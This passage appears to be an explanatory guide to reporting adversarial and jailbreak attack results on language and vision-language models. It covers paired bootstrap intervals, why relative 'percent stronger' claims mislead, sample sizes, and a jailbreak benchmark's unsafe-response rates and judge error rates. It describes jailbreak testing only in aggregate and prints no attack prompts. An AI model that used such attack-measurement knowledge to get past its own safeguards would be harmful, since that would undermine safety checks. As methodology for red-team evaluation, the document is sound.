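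The relative drop is a more stable ratio because it divides by the clean score, which is usually far from zero. In the 1,000-item example, it is 25.7%, with an interval of about 22% to 30%, so its uncertainty relative to its size is about the same as for the drop in points.

### Resampling whole items

In practice, both drops are uncertain, and they share a clean score and a set of items. A bootstrap can handle this without a special formula. It imitates drawing new benchmarks by resampling the one at hand:

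1. Make a table with one row per item and columns for the clean, baseline and new results.
2. Draw 500 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the three scores, both drops and the gain from those rows.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

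The three results for an item must stay together in every draw. Suppose that the clean score is 80% and that the baseline attack breaks 30 answers and corrects 10, as before. The new attack breaks 60 and corrects 10, and 24 of the broken answers and 5 of the corrected ones are the same for both attacks. The intervals are approximately:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline drop | 4.0 points | 1.5 to 6.5 |
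| New drop | 10.0 points | 6.8 to 13.2 |
| Extra points lost | 6.0 points | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| Cut in the remaining score | 7.9% | 4% to 12% |
| Gain in drop | 150% | 60% to 450% |

Resampling the two attacks separately would ignore the correct answers that both turn wrong. The interval for the extra points would widen to between 2 and 10, and the interval for the gain would widen to roughly 35% to 570%.

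*Concise-9B* (2026), a paper on shortening a reasoning model's output, resamples problems 10,000 times for its 95% intervals and calculates both differences and ratios from the same resamples. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) tests every system on the same resampled items and recalculates every metric for each resample. Recalculation matters for a score such as CIDEr, which weights word sequences by how rare they are in the dataset.

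Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, where the standard formula gives the same answer, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. A ratio of two drops probably qualifies. But the bootstrap can't make a ratio reliable when its denominator may be zero. With a baseline drop of 2.0 points, about one resample in eighteen would have a negative baseline drop, and in those resamples a better new attack would appear as a negative gain.

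### Published guidance on error bars

Miller suggests printing the number of questions beside each score and the standard error in brackets below it. For a comparison, the table should also give the paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two sets of results. In an invented example, one model leads another by 2.5 points on a benchmark of 5,000 questions and trails it by 3.1 points on a benchmark of 164, but only the 2.5-point difference is statistically significant.

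The same guidance covers how many items a test needs. Miller's sample-size formula, with no repeated answers, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-item differences / δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the 500-item example, the two attacks produce different results on 52 items, or 10.4%. If that share stayed the same, detecting a 2-point difference between attacks would take about 2,000 items, while many tests of transfer attacks use 100.

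These calculations need results for each item, which two total scores don't provide. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, therefore takes a table of items as input. Wang asks the people who run leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally with several answers from each model, so that others can calculate the noise.

### Paired reporting in the MLCommons benchmark

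Safety testers face a similar problem when they measure jailbreaks, because a model may give some unsafe answers without any attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight language models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent the models each request in plain form, then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Their results cover eleven text-only attacks.

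The paper reports three figures. The baseline unsafe-response rate is the share of unsafe responses to the plain requests, without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of unsafe responses to the rewritten requests. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share with one, which is the absolute drop in safety. Overall, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

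Four of the eleven categories show why all three figures are useful:

| Hazard category | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The attack success rate is almost the same for violent crimes and sexual content, even though the attacks account for nearly all the unsafe responses about violent crimes. On sexual content, the models did slightly better under attack than without it.

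The table also shows that a single response can change a ratio much more than a difference in percentage points. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests per category, giving 192 responses, so the original unsafe rate of 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses. That rate rose to 10.7 times its original value. With one more unsafe response to the plain requests, it would have risen to only 8.0 times, while the difference would have barely changed, from 15.1 to 14.6 points.

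An average gap can hide differences between models. The overall mean was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models averaged about 21, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models had negative gaps. Maple and colleagues say these three may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or produced answers that the automatic judge misread. They also warn against reading the fall from 19.8 points in an earlier version as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

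The benchmark gives no intervals for the overall gap or the hazard table. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results by hazard because they can't yet calculate proper margins of error for them. Each category has only 24 requests, so rewriting each one eleven ways produces many responses but few independent ones. An interval based only on sampling error would also leave out the judge's mistakes.

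When checked against human labels, the judge had passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. If it had flagged safe responses that often across the whole benchmark, it would have rated at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, but the two reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use these error rates to correct the published results.

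### What a results table needs

A table of results for an attack on a vision-language model needs to show each attacked score beside its clean score, with enough detail to prevent common misreadings.

| Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Clean score, beside any published score for the same model | Mistaking a badly run model for a robust or fragile one |
| Attacked score for each attack | Taking a large percentage to mean that the model stopped working |
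| Drop in percentage points | Confusing points with a share of the clean score |
| Floor, and how the researchers measured it | Crediting the model with answers it could give without the image |
| Number of items and of separate images | Reading one or two changed answers as a trend |
| Paired 95% interval | Ranking attacks by sampling error |
| ε and the attacker's access to the model | Comparing attacks that had different limits |
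| Computational budget for each attack | Beating a baseline that stopped too early |
| Success rule, and which items it covers | Comparing rates that count different things |
| Outcome of every item in every condition | Having to take the other entries on trust |

Fox and colleagues report several of these items. They give Llama's clean score beside the much higher one Meta reported. They also list the attack's settings, from 5 steps at ε = 2/255 to 30 steps at 255/255, and say that computing costs kept them from exploring other settings fully. Readers can then ask whether more steps would have lowered the scores further, which is one of the checks Carlini and colleagues recommend.

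The per-item outcomes are the most useful entry and among the easiest to provide. For 500 questions and two attacks, a file with 500 rows and three columns of results is enough to recalculate the scores, the drops, their intervals and the worst result for each item. Adding an identifier for each image lets readers account for repeated images. The file doesn't have to contain the altered images, so researchers can publish it even if they keep the attack private.

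### Rewriting "150% stronger"

Suppose an abstract announces that a new attack is "150% stronger" than an older one, on the strength of the 500-item results above. With invented details for the rest of the test, a complete statement would be:

> The model answers 500 four-option questions, each about a different image. An answer is correct if it names the right option. The model scores 80.0% with the original images (its developer reports 80.6%) and 31.0% with unrelated images. Both attacks are white-box, with ε = 8/255 and 1,000 steps per image. The older attack lowers the score to 76.0%, a drop of 4.0 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5). The new attack lowers it to 70.0%, a drop of 10.0 points (6.8 to 13.2). The new attack's drop is 6.0 points larger (3.2 to 8.8). The accompanying file lists the result for every question in every condition.

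An abstract rarely has room for all of this, but it can include "lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, compared with 76% for the older attack". This is only slightly longer than the original claim, and readers can calculate the 150% from it.

A paper may give a relative figure after the scores if it states the denominator and the figure's own interval, and if the baseline drop is clearly above zero. The example barely meets these conditions. "The drop is 150% larger (60% to 450%)" is accurate, but readers learn little more from it than that the new attack lowered the score more.

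A relative figure is more useful in the earlier example, where the older attack lowers the score from 80 to 30 and the new one lowers it from 80 to 20, a drop 20% larger. If the benchmark has 500 items, and the older attack made 260 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the interval for that 20% is about 10% to 32%, again treating the new attack's drop as exact.
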